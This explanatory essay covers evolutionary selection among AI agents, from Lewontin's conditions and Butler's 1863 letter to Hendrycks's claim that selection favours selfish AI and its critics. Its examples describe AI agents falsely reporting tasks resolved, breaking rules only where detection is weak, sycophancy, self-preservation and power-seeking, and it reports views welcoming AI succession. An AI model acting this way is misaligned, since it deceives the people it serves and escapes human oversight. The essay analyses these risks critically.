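# Evolutionary selection among AI agents and the long-run erosion of human values

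## What it takes for AI systems to evolve

Evolutionary selection among AI agents occurs when some variants of an AI system become more common than others because people, firms or other programs copy them more often. Some writers on AI risk think this could eventually fill the world with systems that spread well but serve human interests badly, even if nobody set out to build one. The argument draws on evolutionary biology, which holds that a population needs to meet only a few conditions to evolve.

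An invented example shows how few conditions evolution requires. A vendor uses one large language model to build 3,000 customer-service agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and sells them to shops, airlines and phone companies. Each client's agent gets its own instructions and a little extra training. In 300 of them, these adjustments happen to produce a bad habit of marking complaints as resolved once the customer stops replying. Clients judge agents by their resolution rates, so these 300 look excellent, and clients order more like them. If each corner-cutting agent leaves an average of 1.2 agents like itself every quarter, while each careful agent leaves exactly one, there will be roughly 2,700 of each kind after three years. Corner-cutting agents will have grown from a tenth of the population to half, even though no single agent has become less honest and no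 one at the vendor chose the result.

### Variation, heredity and fitness

Biologists often take the conditions for evolution from Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. A population will evolve where variation, differences in fitness and heredity occur together (the Lewontin conditions). Fitness here is only the rate at which others copy a variant, imitate it or use it as the basis of a successor. An agent that customers hate can have high fitness if the people who sign the contracts never hear from customers. Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies or successors than others. A lineage is a system and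 all its successors.

The list leaves out two things most people would expect, a mechanism of inheritance and scarcity. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he thought cultural inheritance could meet this requirement as well as genes. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster, so the mix of AI agents could change even if they didn't compete for customers or chips.

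AI systems can inherit traits from earlier systems in several ways, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the paper at the center of most of the recent debate. This matters because heredity is the condition for evolution that looks doubtful for software. A vendor can copy an agent or fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so that the new model keeps most of what the old one had. A rival can also collect transcripts from successful agents and train its own model to behave the same way, which passes on the behavior even though the two systems share no code. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time.

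This makes the condition easy to meet, perhaps too easy, since almost every technology meets it if any resemblance counts as heredity. How faithfully a particular trait carries over matters more. A habit of falsely marking work "resolved" survives copying perfectly, survives fine-tuning unless the new examples happen to discourage it, and survives imitation only if it shows up in the transcripts. Retraining might also push every successor in the same direction, whatever its parent was like. That would be a transmission bias, a cause of change that biologists separate from selection using the Price equation.

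A trait can also spread by luck, which biologists call random drift. If an airline happens to buy 400 agents that greet people with "Hiya", the greeting becomes more common even though it had nothing to do with the purchase. Or a trait can spread alongside a useful one, for example if the contractor who wrote the corner-cutting instructions also liked "Hiya". Hendrycks deals with such cases in an appendix, using a stricter version of the conditions from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) reviewed the standard summaries and proposed new ones. In the stricter version, variants with the trait must leave more descendants partly because of the trait. Sales figures alone can't show this, so someone would have to change the greeting and see whether orders fell.

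Fitness also depends on the selector, meaning whoever or whatever determines which variants have successors: a developer, a buyer, a user, or an unsupervised environment. Lewontin describes an experiment in Sol Spiegelman's laboratory in which strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained an inhibiting chemical, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The advantage of corner-cutting may likewise depend on the selector. If clients read the transcripts, its fitness might fall from 1.2 to 1, or well below it.

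Lewontin's conditions are therefore best read as a conditional statement: if they apply to a trait, we should expect the trait to evolve. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reads his later version, from 1985, this way. We can't infer from the conditions alone how fast the trait will evolve or which variant will win.

### What exactly evolves

So far this report has treated "the agent" as the thing that evolves, which is a simplification. A working agent has several layers. The lowest is the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, perhaps with a fine-tuned variant on top. The next is the agent software, ordinary code that gives the model tools and a memory. Above that are the prompt, which gives standing instructions in plain language, and the persona, which is the name and manner that customers meet. A company is behind all of it. Most of these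 can spread without the rest, and what is selected depends on which one you consider.

If the unit of selection is the original weights, the example contains no selection, since all 3,000 agents started from the same ones. Selection among base models happens when vendors choose between developers, presumably mostly on capability and price. If the bad habit came from fine-tuning, the unit is the fine-tuned variant, and clients are selecting among variants without knowing it. If the habit comes from the agent software, such as a rule that closes a ticket after ten minutes without a reply, replacing the model with a more honest one won't remove it. Prompts are copied and pasted, and one prompt can stay in use through several models, so selection favours prompts that work on many systems and that employees like to share. A persona does well when customers grow attached to it, which is different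 from solving their problems. If the unit is the company, the agents' honesty is one factor in its success, along with the sales team and the lawyers.

Philosophers of biology have argued about the same question for decades, partly because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, they had conflated two questions. One is about replicators (the things whose structure passes into copies), and the other is about interactors (the things that meet the environment as a whole and do well or badly in it). For AI systems, the replicator will often be the prompt or the weights, and the interactor will be the deployed agent.

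Selection can also pull in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies at the expense of the normal one inside the cell, but any mould left with only the abnormal kind dies. Something similar could happen inside the vendor. Teams might copy the corner-cutting prompt from one another because it lifts their monthly figures, and the firm might then lose its biggest clients when an auditor reads the logs. Whether the habit spreads depends on which process is faster, so the claim that "AI systems will evolve to be deceptive" is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which selection acts.

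Lewontin showed that the principles apply equally well to molecules, cells, populations and species, but he also remarked that biologists widely accepted selection above and below the level of the individual despite having little direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to AI development, which is easy to describe in Lewontin's terms. It is much harder to show that selection, rather than ordinary engineering, caused a given change.

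### Breeders, wild selection and "selfish" systems

Clients who order more of the agents with good figures aren't trying to breed anything. Darwin knew the type. As Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, recall, he opened the *Origin of Species* with "methodical" selection, where a breeder has a result in mind, moved on to "unconscious" selection, where people merely favour the specimens they like, and only then came to nature. The Lewontin conditions hold in every one of these cases, because they don't specify who does the selecting. What marks off a domesticated population, on the usual biological criterion, is that people control its reproduction. When they lose that control, the population goes feral. (House cats, most of which choose their own mates, are at best half domesticated.)

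In the full sense, domesticated selection means that people control reproduction and get the traits they choose, as a good breeder does. The customer-service agents fit this definition only partly, because humans approve every copy but nobody wanted the trait that spread. Feral AI agents would rent servers, install altered copies of themselves and persist for as long as they could pay the bill, with survival alone determining what spreads.

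Hendrycks declines to use the distinction between natural and artificial selection in his main argument. He says that people who are nominally in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve, since breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Both sides accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they disagree about what the systems would evolve into.

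Hendrycks argues that selection favors "selfish" systems, by which he means variants that tend to increase their own propagation at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. His examples are parasites. The lancet liver fluke gets inside grazing animals by infecting an ant and driving it to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests so it doesn't have to feed its chicks. Neither animal needs bad motives or any idea of its own fitness. The corner-cutting agent is selfish in the same sense, at the expense of customers whose complaints have no effect.

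Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is very wide, though. He applies it to a system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless, and to one so charming that its owner objects to switching it off. He also applies it to information rather than individuals. A worker bee that dies defending the hive is altruistic as an individual, but her death benefits the genes she shares with her relatives. By the same reasoning, he often describes AIs that help one another and ignore humans as selfish. Boudry and Friederich show that such a label can describe something harmless. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, and in a sense this would be true. They suggest that an AI agent is selfish in the everyday sense if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Evidence that an AI meets Hendrycks's definition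 is not evidence that it is selfish in this everyday sense.

### A change in the population, not in any member

People who worry about advanced AI often have a single system in mind. For example, developers might reward answers that look right and end up with a model that has a goal they never intended. Even a harmless goal could lead to danger through instrumental convergence, in which a capable system has reason to stay switched on and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside as a separate argument because it requires no competitors and no history of selection.

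Evolutionary selection can change a population even if none of its members change. An inspector could find every one of the original customer-service agents the same in the twelfth quarter as in the first, although the industry had changed around them. The agents that seek the most power are also not always the fittest. Hendrycks notes that an agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to create offspring, and that an agent may spread its kind by sacrificing itself for relatives. He doubts that the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, would be very fit among rivals without such an obsession.

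In practice the problems contribute to each other. Faulty training is a likely source of the variants that selection acts on, including the 300 agents' habit. But the problems need different remedies, because correcting one agent, or all the agents of one careful developer, does little if clients still prefer agents that haven't been corrected.

### Value erosion, value drift and the singleton

Value erosion is the long-run loss of things people care about because agents that sacrifice them compete better. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, argues that firms or states in a race cut corners on safety when it slows them down, and that the same pressure applies to anything else of value that reduces performance. He suggests privacy and relative equality as possible present-day examples. Over a long enough time, he writes, competition could pull the future towards what is most adaptive and away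 from what is good. This could happen in two ways. A vendor may give up honesty to keep its clients, or honest vendors may go out of business while the others grow. Only the second is selection in the strict sense, though imitation blurs the distinction. Both require a trade-off between the value and competitive success. Where buyers can see quality and will pay for it, competition may protect the value instead.

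Dafoe considers the objection that history does not fit this picture, since technology and competition have on the whole made people richer and freer. He replies that life did not obviously improve after the neolithic revolution, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour, especially educated free labour, more productive. AI could end that if it replaces more labour than it complements and makes governments less dependent on their citizens' support. This reply is a conjecture about labour more than about evolution, but it shows why the gains of the past two centuries are weak evidence about the next one.

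Value drift, a broader term, means any cumulative change in the values of successive systems, whatever the cause. It can happen without competition between systems. The Alignment Forum's entry *Value drift* also applies the term to people, whose values shift with experience. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, written with Westover and Khandelwal, proposes an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" that a system that starts out aligned with its developers' intentions will drift out of alignment after enough successive modifications, even if each modification selects for alignment by a fixed, unreliable measure. The post illustrates this with one imagined AI researcher whose long-term memory keeps growing. Its author doesn't claim that the hypothesis always holds.

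How far either process could go depends on who is in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The agency might be a government or a machine. A singleton could allow many kinds of agent and still forbid those that cut corners, without losing ground to a rival. In a world of many competitors, a vendor that forbids them may lose business to vendors that don't. But a singleton could still drift. It could retrain its systems or replace its officials, and after enough rounds it could pursue goals its founders would have hated.

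## How the idea of machine evolution developed from 1863 to today

People worried about machines that multiply long before anyone had a theory of evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two and ends up with two working brooms, goes back at least to Lucian in the second century. Darwin's theory makes the story more worrying, because the brooms hardest to destroy are the ones that go on to multiply. Writers applied the theory to machinery almost immediately. By 1880 they had developed most parts of today's argument, along with several it doesn't need.

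### Butler and the breeding of machines

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of machines that reproduce and evolve, draws mostly on English-language writing and begins with Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who read the *Origin of Species* soon after moving to New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. His example was the small lump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table and had shrunk with disuse. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because people remove useless parts faster than nature does.

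This is close to domesticated selection, since people choose every machine that gets built. Butler nevertheless expected people to become the domestic animals. He reasoned that machines would treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. That reason for kindness would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought possible but remote. He also expected machines to be morally superior to us, free of envy and avarice, but still called for the immediate destruction of every one of them. If people replied that this was impossible, he argued, that would prove their servitude had already begun.

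Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise that once persuaded a country to destroy its machines. Some reviewers read the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd, but Butler denied any such intention in a preface. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

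He then answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. Red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and he argues that people play the bee's role for machines. He also thinks it doesn't matter that no steam engine ever built another, because each part of an engine has its own specialised "breeders". The same answer applies to AI agents that cannot copy themselves, since Lewontin's conditions do not specify who does the copying.

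A harder objection is that a machine which stops serving people goes out of use, so machines can only become better servants. The treatise answers that machines cannot struggle with one another but have got people to do the struggling for them, since anyone who fails to adopt the better machine and scrap the worse one falls behind other people. Butler published this argument about 150 years before Hendrycks made the similar claim that the people nominally in charge of AI mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. The treatise adds that machines have preyed on people's preference for material over spiritual interests. On this view, buyers' wants shape machines only insofar as those wants affect what they buy.

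In the novel, the citizens accept the argument and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. The civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country. The one serious opponent argues that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body, and so cannot be a rival species.

### Selection without a breeder

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined machines evolving without a human breeder. In a paper written for a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867 but not published until 1994, he described a machine that learned by association, with a brain made of wheels and connecting bands. Taylor and Dorin quote him as further suggesting that such a machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation".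 Marshall's sketch includes variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879), a chapter of her last book, treats the subject as a comic argument. Her narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, and wonders whether machines will supersede us. His friend Trost answers much as the opponent in *Erewhon* did, that machines are extensions of the human body and will cease when we do. The narrator replies that a machine might one day find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding, whether or not someone designed it to. Natural selection would then drive out people, who would already be feeble from having nothing to do.

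Two ideas in this chapter were more original than the takeover. Eliot's narrator defines the "fittest" as whatever persists most and absorbs new material best, so winning doesn't imply deserving to win. He also supposes that the winners might feel nothing, and that the planet could fill with beings that carry out processes as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

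The narrator's reasoning assumes that consciousness does nothing useful. That alone isn't enough, because selection cannot remove something that has no effect on fitness, so he also treats consciousness as a burden that a leaner competitor could do without. Whether consciousness is useless, or a burden, is an open question about minds that the theory of selection can't settle. Eliot has her narrator admit that nobody really holds these premises. Bostrom considered the same possibility seriously in a 2004 essay.

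### Turing and the storytellers

Turing (1951) applied Butler's idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so "at some stage" we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, an article on Turing's views of machine intelligence, quotes the passage. Turing reached Butler's conclusion without relying on variation or selection. He replaced the evolutionary route with a faster one, in which machines simply become more capable than people.

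Novelists and magazine writers had meanwhile made evolving machines a stock subject. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a more intelligent machine to fight them, that machine designs a better one, and the last in the series repels the invasion but is the only thing left alive on Earth. Before they die, the last two humans take comfort in thinking that the machines are humanity's children and will continue evolution in bodies that don't sicken or decay. Campbell calls this process evolution, although each improvement is deliberately designed.

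Stanisław Lem told a very different story in *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where machines left by a vanished civilisation have been fighting and reproducing for millions of years. The survivors are swarms of tiny metal flies. Each fly is almost mindless, but the swarms have wiped out far larger and cleverer machines, and they defeat the humans too, without planning to.

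The writers discussed in Taylor and Dorin's survey mostly treated the evolution of ever more intelligent machines as inevitable. Among them, only Karel Čapek gave much attention to whether people could control the machines' reproduction. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", rebel robots surround a factory whose owners can bargain only with the secret formula for making more robots.

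### Tierra

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that people would keep artificial life as a helper and let it evolve freely only in experiments. The ecologist Tom Ray ran such an experiment at the start of the 1990s with a system called Tierra. He set aside a block of computer memory, the "soup", and placed in it one 80-instruction program, which he had written by hand to do nothing but copy itself. The program found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started the copy running independently.

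The programs took turns on the processor. When the soup filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted some of them, generally the oldest, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. Ray also had the system flip bits at random and occasionally make copying mistakes, so descendants varied. He set no target for the programs, and a program's fitness was just the number of copies it left before the reaper deleted it.

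Short programs took less time to copy, so they had an advantage unless Ray gave long ones extra processor time. Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost their copying section. They couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let any program run instructions stored in its neighbours' memory, though not overwrite them, so the short programs used the copying section of a full-length neighbour. Ray called them parasites. They didn't damage their hosts' code, but they took up memory. When they had crowded out most of the hosts, too few copying sections were left for them to use, and the parasites declined too.

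Hosts then appeared that the parasites couldn't use, followed by parasites that could get past the new defence. Some full-length programs, which Ray named hyper-parasites, captured a parasite's processor time when it tried to run their copying section, and used that time to copy themselves. Later, programs appeared that could reproduce only with the help of others like them, followed by cheats that exploited the cooperation. Parasites had also appeared in an experiment in 1953, when the mathematician Nils Barricelli set numbers copying themselves in the memory of an early computer at Princeton.

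Boudry doubts that today's AI evolves in this way, but he accepts Tierra as a case of selection without human oversight, safely confined to a sandbox. Tierra is good evidence that software can evolve exploitation that no programmer wanted. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, and the sandbox is only one reason. Ray also supplied a working replicator and let programs run each other's code, which made parasites possible even though he didn't plan them. All the variation in Tierra came from random errors, whereas engineers write most changes to AI systems on purpose.

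### Progress, replacement and indifference

Writers on this subject have often failed to distinguish three claims. The first is that evolution is progress, so whatever comes later is higher or better. The second is that machines will replace people. The third is that selection favors whichever variants leave more copies, so traits people value, such as honesty or a capacity for joy, make a difference only if they affect the copying.

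Butler's letter and Campbell's story both combine the idea of progress with the idea that machines will replace humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec did the same in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected machines to take over from biological life because culture and technology now change so much faster than genes. George Dyson, a historian of technology, borrowed Butler's title for *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), in which he described a collective intelligence evolving in the world's computer networks. He wrote that he was on nature's side but suspected that nature was on the side of the machines. Boudry and Friederich complain that many early predictions, and some recent ones, rest on an outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection, which would make machines the obvious next stage. They credit Hendrycks with starting from Lewontin's conditions instead.

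Each claim can be true without the others. Lem's metal flies replace superior rivals, so there is replacement without progress. Turing's machines take control without any selection. In Tierra, selection favored only copying, but the programs did not replace anyone, and evolution often made them simpler. The shortest self-copying program to emerge had 22 instructions, about a quarter as many as Ray's original.

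The modern argument depends only on the claim about indifference. The corner-cutting customer-service agents would have spread just as fast if they had been less intelligent than the careful ones, and honest complaint-handling can become rare without humans losing control of anything. Value erosion works the same way on a larger scale, though each case requires evidence that the valued trait is a handicap. Hendrycks concludes, rather than assumes, that AIs may displace people.

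### Whether to welcome the successors

Some writers expect machines to replace us and welcome it. Moravec compared future robots to children who outgrow their parents. The robots would inherit human culture and take it further than biological people could, so he saw their success as largely ours. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, describes humanity as a stepping stone on the universe's path towards greater complexity. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and we should prepare for it instead of resisting.

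This view is harder to dismiss than it may sound, because if our successors were wiser and happier than we are, preferring humans just because they are human would look like prejudice. Butler seems to have seen the problem. The narrator of his treatise says he is as horrified by the thought of non-human successors as by that of non-human ancestors, which Darwin's readers had recently learned they had.

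The usual reply is that the case for succession confuses what evolves with what is good. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's defender, warned against this confusion in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He said that "fittest" sounds like "best", but that if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. Being inevitable wouldn't make succession good either, since many inevitable things are bad. Complexity is not obviously valuable in itself, since the silent planet that Eliot's narrator imagines is also very complex.

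Someone who favours succession can avoid the mistake by giving a separate reason to value the successors, such as their knowledge or happiness. But winning a competition is no evidence that they would have either, unless knowledge or happiness helped them win. Anyone who hopes for knowledgeable and happy AI successors therefore has much the same reason to worry about selection as someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

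## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set himself an ambitious task in his 2023 paper: to predict the character of future AI agents without knowing how anyone will build them. People predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, he points out, and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. If selection is going to act on AI agents whatever their design, we can ask what selection usually favours. He compresses his answer into two claims, that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it gives rise to selfish behaviour. A popular version, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), appeared in TIME that May. Spelled out, the argument runs:

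1. Populations of AI agents will meet the Lewontin conditions.
2. Competition among firms and among states will be strong enough to override what developers intend.
3. Selection tends to produce behaviour that is selfish in the technical sense.
4. The mechanisms that make animals and people altruistic will not extend to the way AIs treat humans.
5. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish.

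Boudry and Friederich, his main critics, accept the first premise, so the dispute is mostly about the rest. But his reasons for expecting variety and fast turnover also bear on how strong selection would be.

### Many agents and short generations

Hendrycks begins with a hopeful scenario that he considers highly improbable. A lab called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, sells it cheaply enough that nobody bothers to build a rival, and never abuses its position, so nearly all capable AIs turn out as its researchers intended. But armies, companies and private users want different things from an agent and will adapt it in different ways, and a varied group of agents tends to make better decisions and is less likely to fail all at once. Hendrycks also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in population genetics that a population adapts at a rate proportional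 to its variation. Only heritable variation in fitness counts, though, so thousands of agents that differ only in how they greet users may not adapt at all.

He expects AI to evolve much faster than animals do, because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. He imagines AIs that revise their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand revisions an hour, an eighty-year human life would span about 700 million generations. But a revision only counts as a generation if something tests it against the alternatives. A vendor could rewrite its customer-service agents a thousand times an hour, but clients who placed orders once a quarter would still select among them only four times a year. Very fast evolution would require very fast selection, such as by an automated test, and the agents would then evolve to pass that test.

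### Competition and what developers intend

Hendrycks uses a second story, which he labels fictional, speculative and far from certain, to explain how developers' intentions could stop mattering. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning an advertising campaign, and side-constraints on how to pursue them, such as "don't lie". At first managers check what the agents produce. After months with nothing to correct they stop, because checking costs money. One firm, whose agent has produced good adverts from detailed briefs for a year, realises it can just ask for another campaign. Later it gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step is profitable, and firms that refuse lose business to firms that don't. Eventually AIs run the projects that develop the next AIs.

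States face the same pressure with higher stakes. In one of his examples, leaders at war believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, which could kill everyone on Earth, but that refusing means certain defeat. He thinks rational leaders might take the risk. The example depends heavily on defeat being certain. If restraint only raised the chance of defeat from 50% to 60%, accepting a 10% chance of killing everyone to avoid that increase would be a terrible decision.

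Hendrycks argues that competition has been eroding AI safety for decades, because developers competing to build the most impressive models gave up transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees. His evidence begins with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched over 200 million moves a second using explicit rules that engineers could inspect, and they understood what each of its separate components did. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It became far stronger than Deep Blue and could also learn Go, but its reasons for preferring one move to another were much harder to see. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

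This is decent evidence that developers will give up safety properties for performance, but weak evidence that their systems are becoming selfish. A system can be opaque without spreading at anyone's expense, and Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess.

Competition has also coincided with large improvements in safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines publish their safety records because passengers care about them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich's second example is nuclear power, where safety standards rose over the decades even though critics had predicted that operators competing to build cheap reactors would weaken them.

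Hendrycks also uses aviation as a model for regulating AI. He cites a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years, which he credits to the regulator that must approve every new aircraft design. So both sides accept that safety can improve in a competitive industry if customers can see it or inspectors can enforce it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to inspect. A reactor fails in specific, well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose agent could fail in ways nobody has anticipated, and its developers can't fully explain how it works.

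### When breaking the rules pays

In Hendrycks's story, some less responsible firms replace the constraint "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that agents with the weaker constraint will generally outperform the others because they have more options. Such an agent may seldom break the law, but it can when doing so would be useful and nobody would notice.

Whether selection favours rule-breaking agents depends on the gain from cheating, the size of the fine and the detection rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that breaking a rule brings in 10 and the fine is 100. If inspectors detect 5% of violations, each violation costs an average of 5 in fines, which leaves an expected gain of 5. A firm whose agents break the rule 100 times can expect to keep 500, which it can spend on more agents of the same kind. If inspectors detect 20%, the average fine per violation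 rises to 20, and the firm can expect to lose 10 each time. If agents spread according to what they earn, rule-breakers spread when the detection rate is below 10% and decline when it is above 10%, even if the agents and their rivals stay the same. Fiercer competition might raise the gain from cheating, but a larger fine or better detection could offset it.

Hendrycks has a good answer to this: intelligent rule-breakers don't break every rule. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, and he cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that predatory people mostly hold back when they might be punished. Suppose inspectors detect 5% of violations in half of an agent's situations and 20% in the other half. The average detection rate is 12.5%, which is above the break-even point, so an agent that always breaks the rule loses 2.5 per situation.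 But an agent that breaks it only in the poorly policed half gains an average of 2.5 per situation. Enforcement can therefore look adequate overall while selective rule-breaking remains profitable. Hendrycks also gives the example of Volkswagen, which did something similar when it installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests.

Fines also have to reach whoever decides which agents to copy, and do so in time. If a firm closes before its case comes to court, other firms may already have copied its agents.

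The calculation leaves out what customers would pay for an agent that won't cheat. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked whether people really want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't look for ruthless employees. If clients could tell honest agents from cheats and paid an extra 3 per situation for one they didn't have to watch, the honest agent would do better than even the careful cheat, which gains only 2.5.

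### The traits Hendrycks expects to recur

Eyes evolved independently in many branches of life, an example of convergent evolution. Hendrycks speculates that AI systems from different developers could similarly converge on certain traits. These include being useful, which makes people more likely to adopt a system, and only appearing useful. Trainers reward answers they believe to be true, so when they are wrong, a model that repeats their mistake scores better than one that corrects it. This could produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a related process in which repeated alignment testing can entrench deceptive beliefs that score well.

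He also expects selection to favour self-preservation. A company is more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to switch off than one it has built into its daily operations. The second AI need not want to survive, since it could last because its software is so tangled that nobody dares to touch it. The last trait he proposes is power-seeking. An agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it and order others like it.

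Appearing more useful than it is would be the easiest harmful trait for selection to favour in an agent, because the people choosing agents only have to be capable of mistakes. Selection favours power-seeking only if an owner benefits from the agent's growing influence and either misses the danger or accepts it.

Hendrycks draws largely on animals for evidence that selection tends towards selfishness. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner, and by one estimate this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them. More generally, in a population of altruists, an individual that takes help without giving any does better than the rest, so unconditional generosity tends not to last. Altruism does survive where it benefits relatives or where others repay it, but Hendrycks argues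 that neither condition would protect humans from AIs that are unrelated to us and have nothing to gain from us. Boudry doubts that AI will escape human control of its reproduction any time soon, but in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he still calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

### From selfish to hostile

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a broad technical sense. It covers an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, and an AI that helps engineers build better systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human oversight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and repeats both examples. The definition would also cover the mechanical loom, because it spread at the expense of hand weavers.

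Hendrycks warns of a world of intelligent lifeforms that are "indifferent or actively hostile to us". *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of his later AI safety textbook, describes selfish systems as ones "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing". The objection is that he establishes selfishness only in a weak sense, while these claims need a stronger one. Boudry and Friederich find a similar shift in his use of "natural selection". They argue that he starts from a minimal definition that even dog breeding satisfies, but that his predictions are plausible only for selection that nobody guides.

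Hendrycks himself says that the fittest agents may not be the ones that seek power or preserve themselves, which makes the problem worse. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. Yet in his main story he uses "selfishness" to sum up agents that deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves. If an agent can have some of these traits without the others, evidence that AI agents are selfish would not show that they seek power, and each trait would need its own argument.

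"Deception" covers a similar range of behaviours. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks distinguishes fixed camouflage, tricks learned by trial and error, deception that relies on a model of what someone else thinks, and self-deception. The agents that mark complaints as resolved deceive their clients roughly as a camouflaged insect deceives a bird, so selection for that habit is not evidence that selection favours agents that plan lies.

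The best reply is that AIs could cause disaster without being hostile. Hendrycks notes that most people have no wish to harm gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals. Powerful AIs that were indifferent to us could endanger us in the same way. This seems right, and it means the argument doesn't depend on malice. But indifference alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, so the argument then depends largely on claims about how capable AIs will become, how far their needs will conflict with ours and whether we could stop them.

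Hendrycks also describes how selfish behaviour could become a selfish goal, a process he calls fitness convergence. If AIs could edit their own values, those that valued propagation above everything else might outcompete those that also cared about beauty or friendship. A commenter in *AI and Evolution*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, considers a similar worry, that AIs which care about human welfare will spend resources on it while their rivals spend everything on copying themselves. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much they spend. An AI that spent a thousandth of its resources on people would fall behind very slowly, and might not fall behind at all if people preferred to deal with it. Fitness convergence is therefore most plausible where AIs rewrite their own values and people have little say in which AIs survive.

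### Some selection and dominant selection

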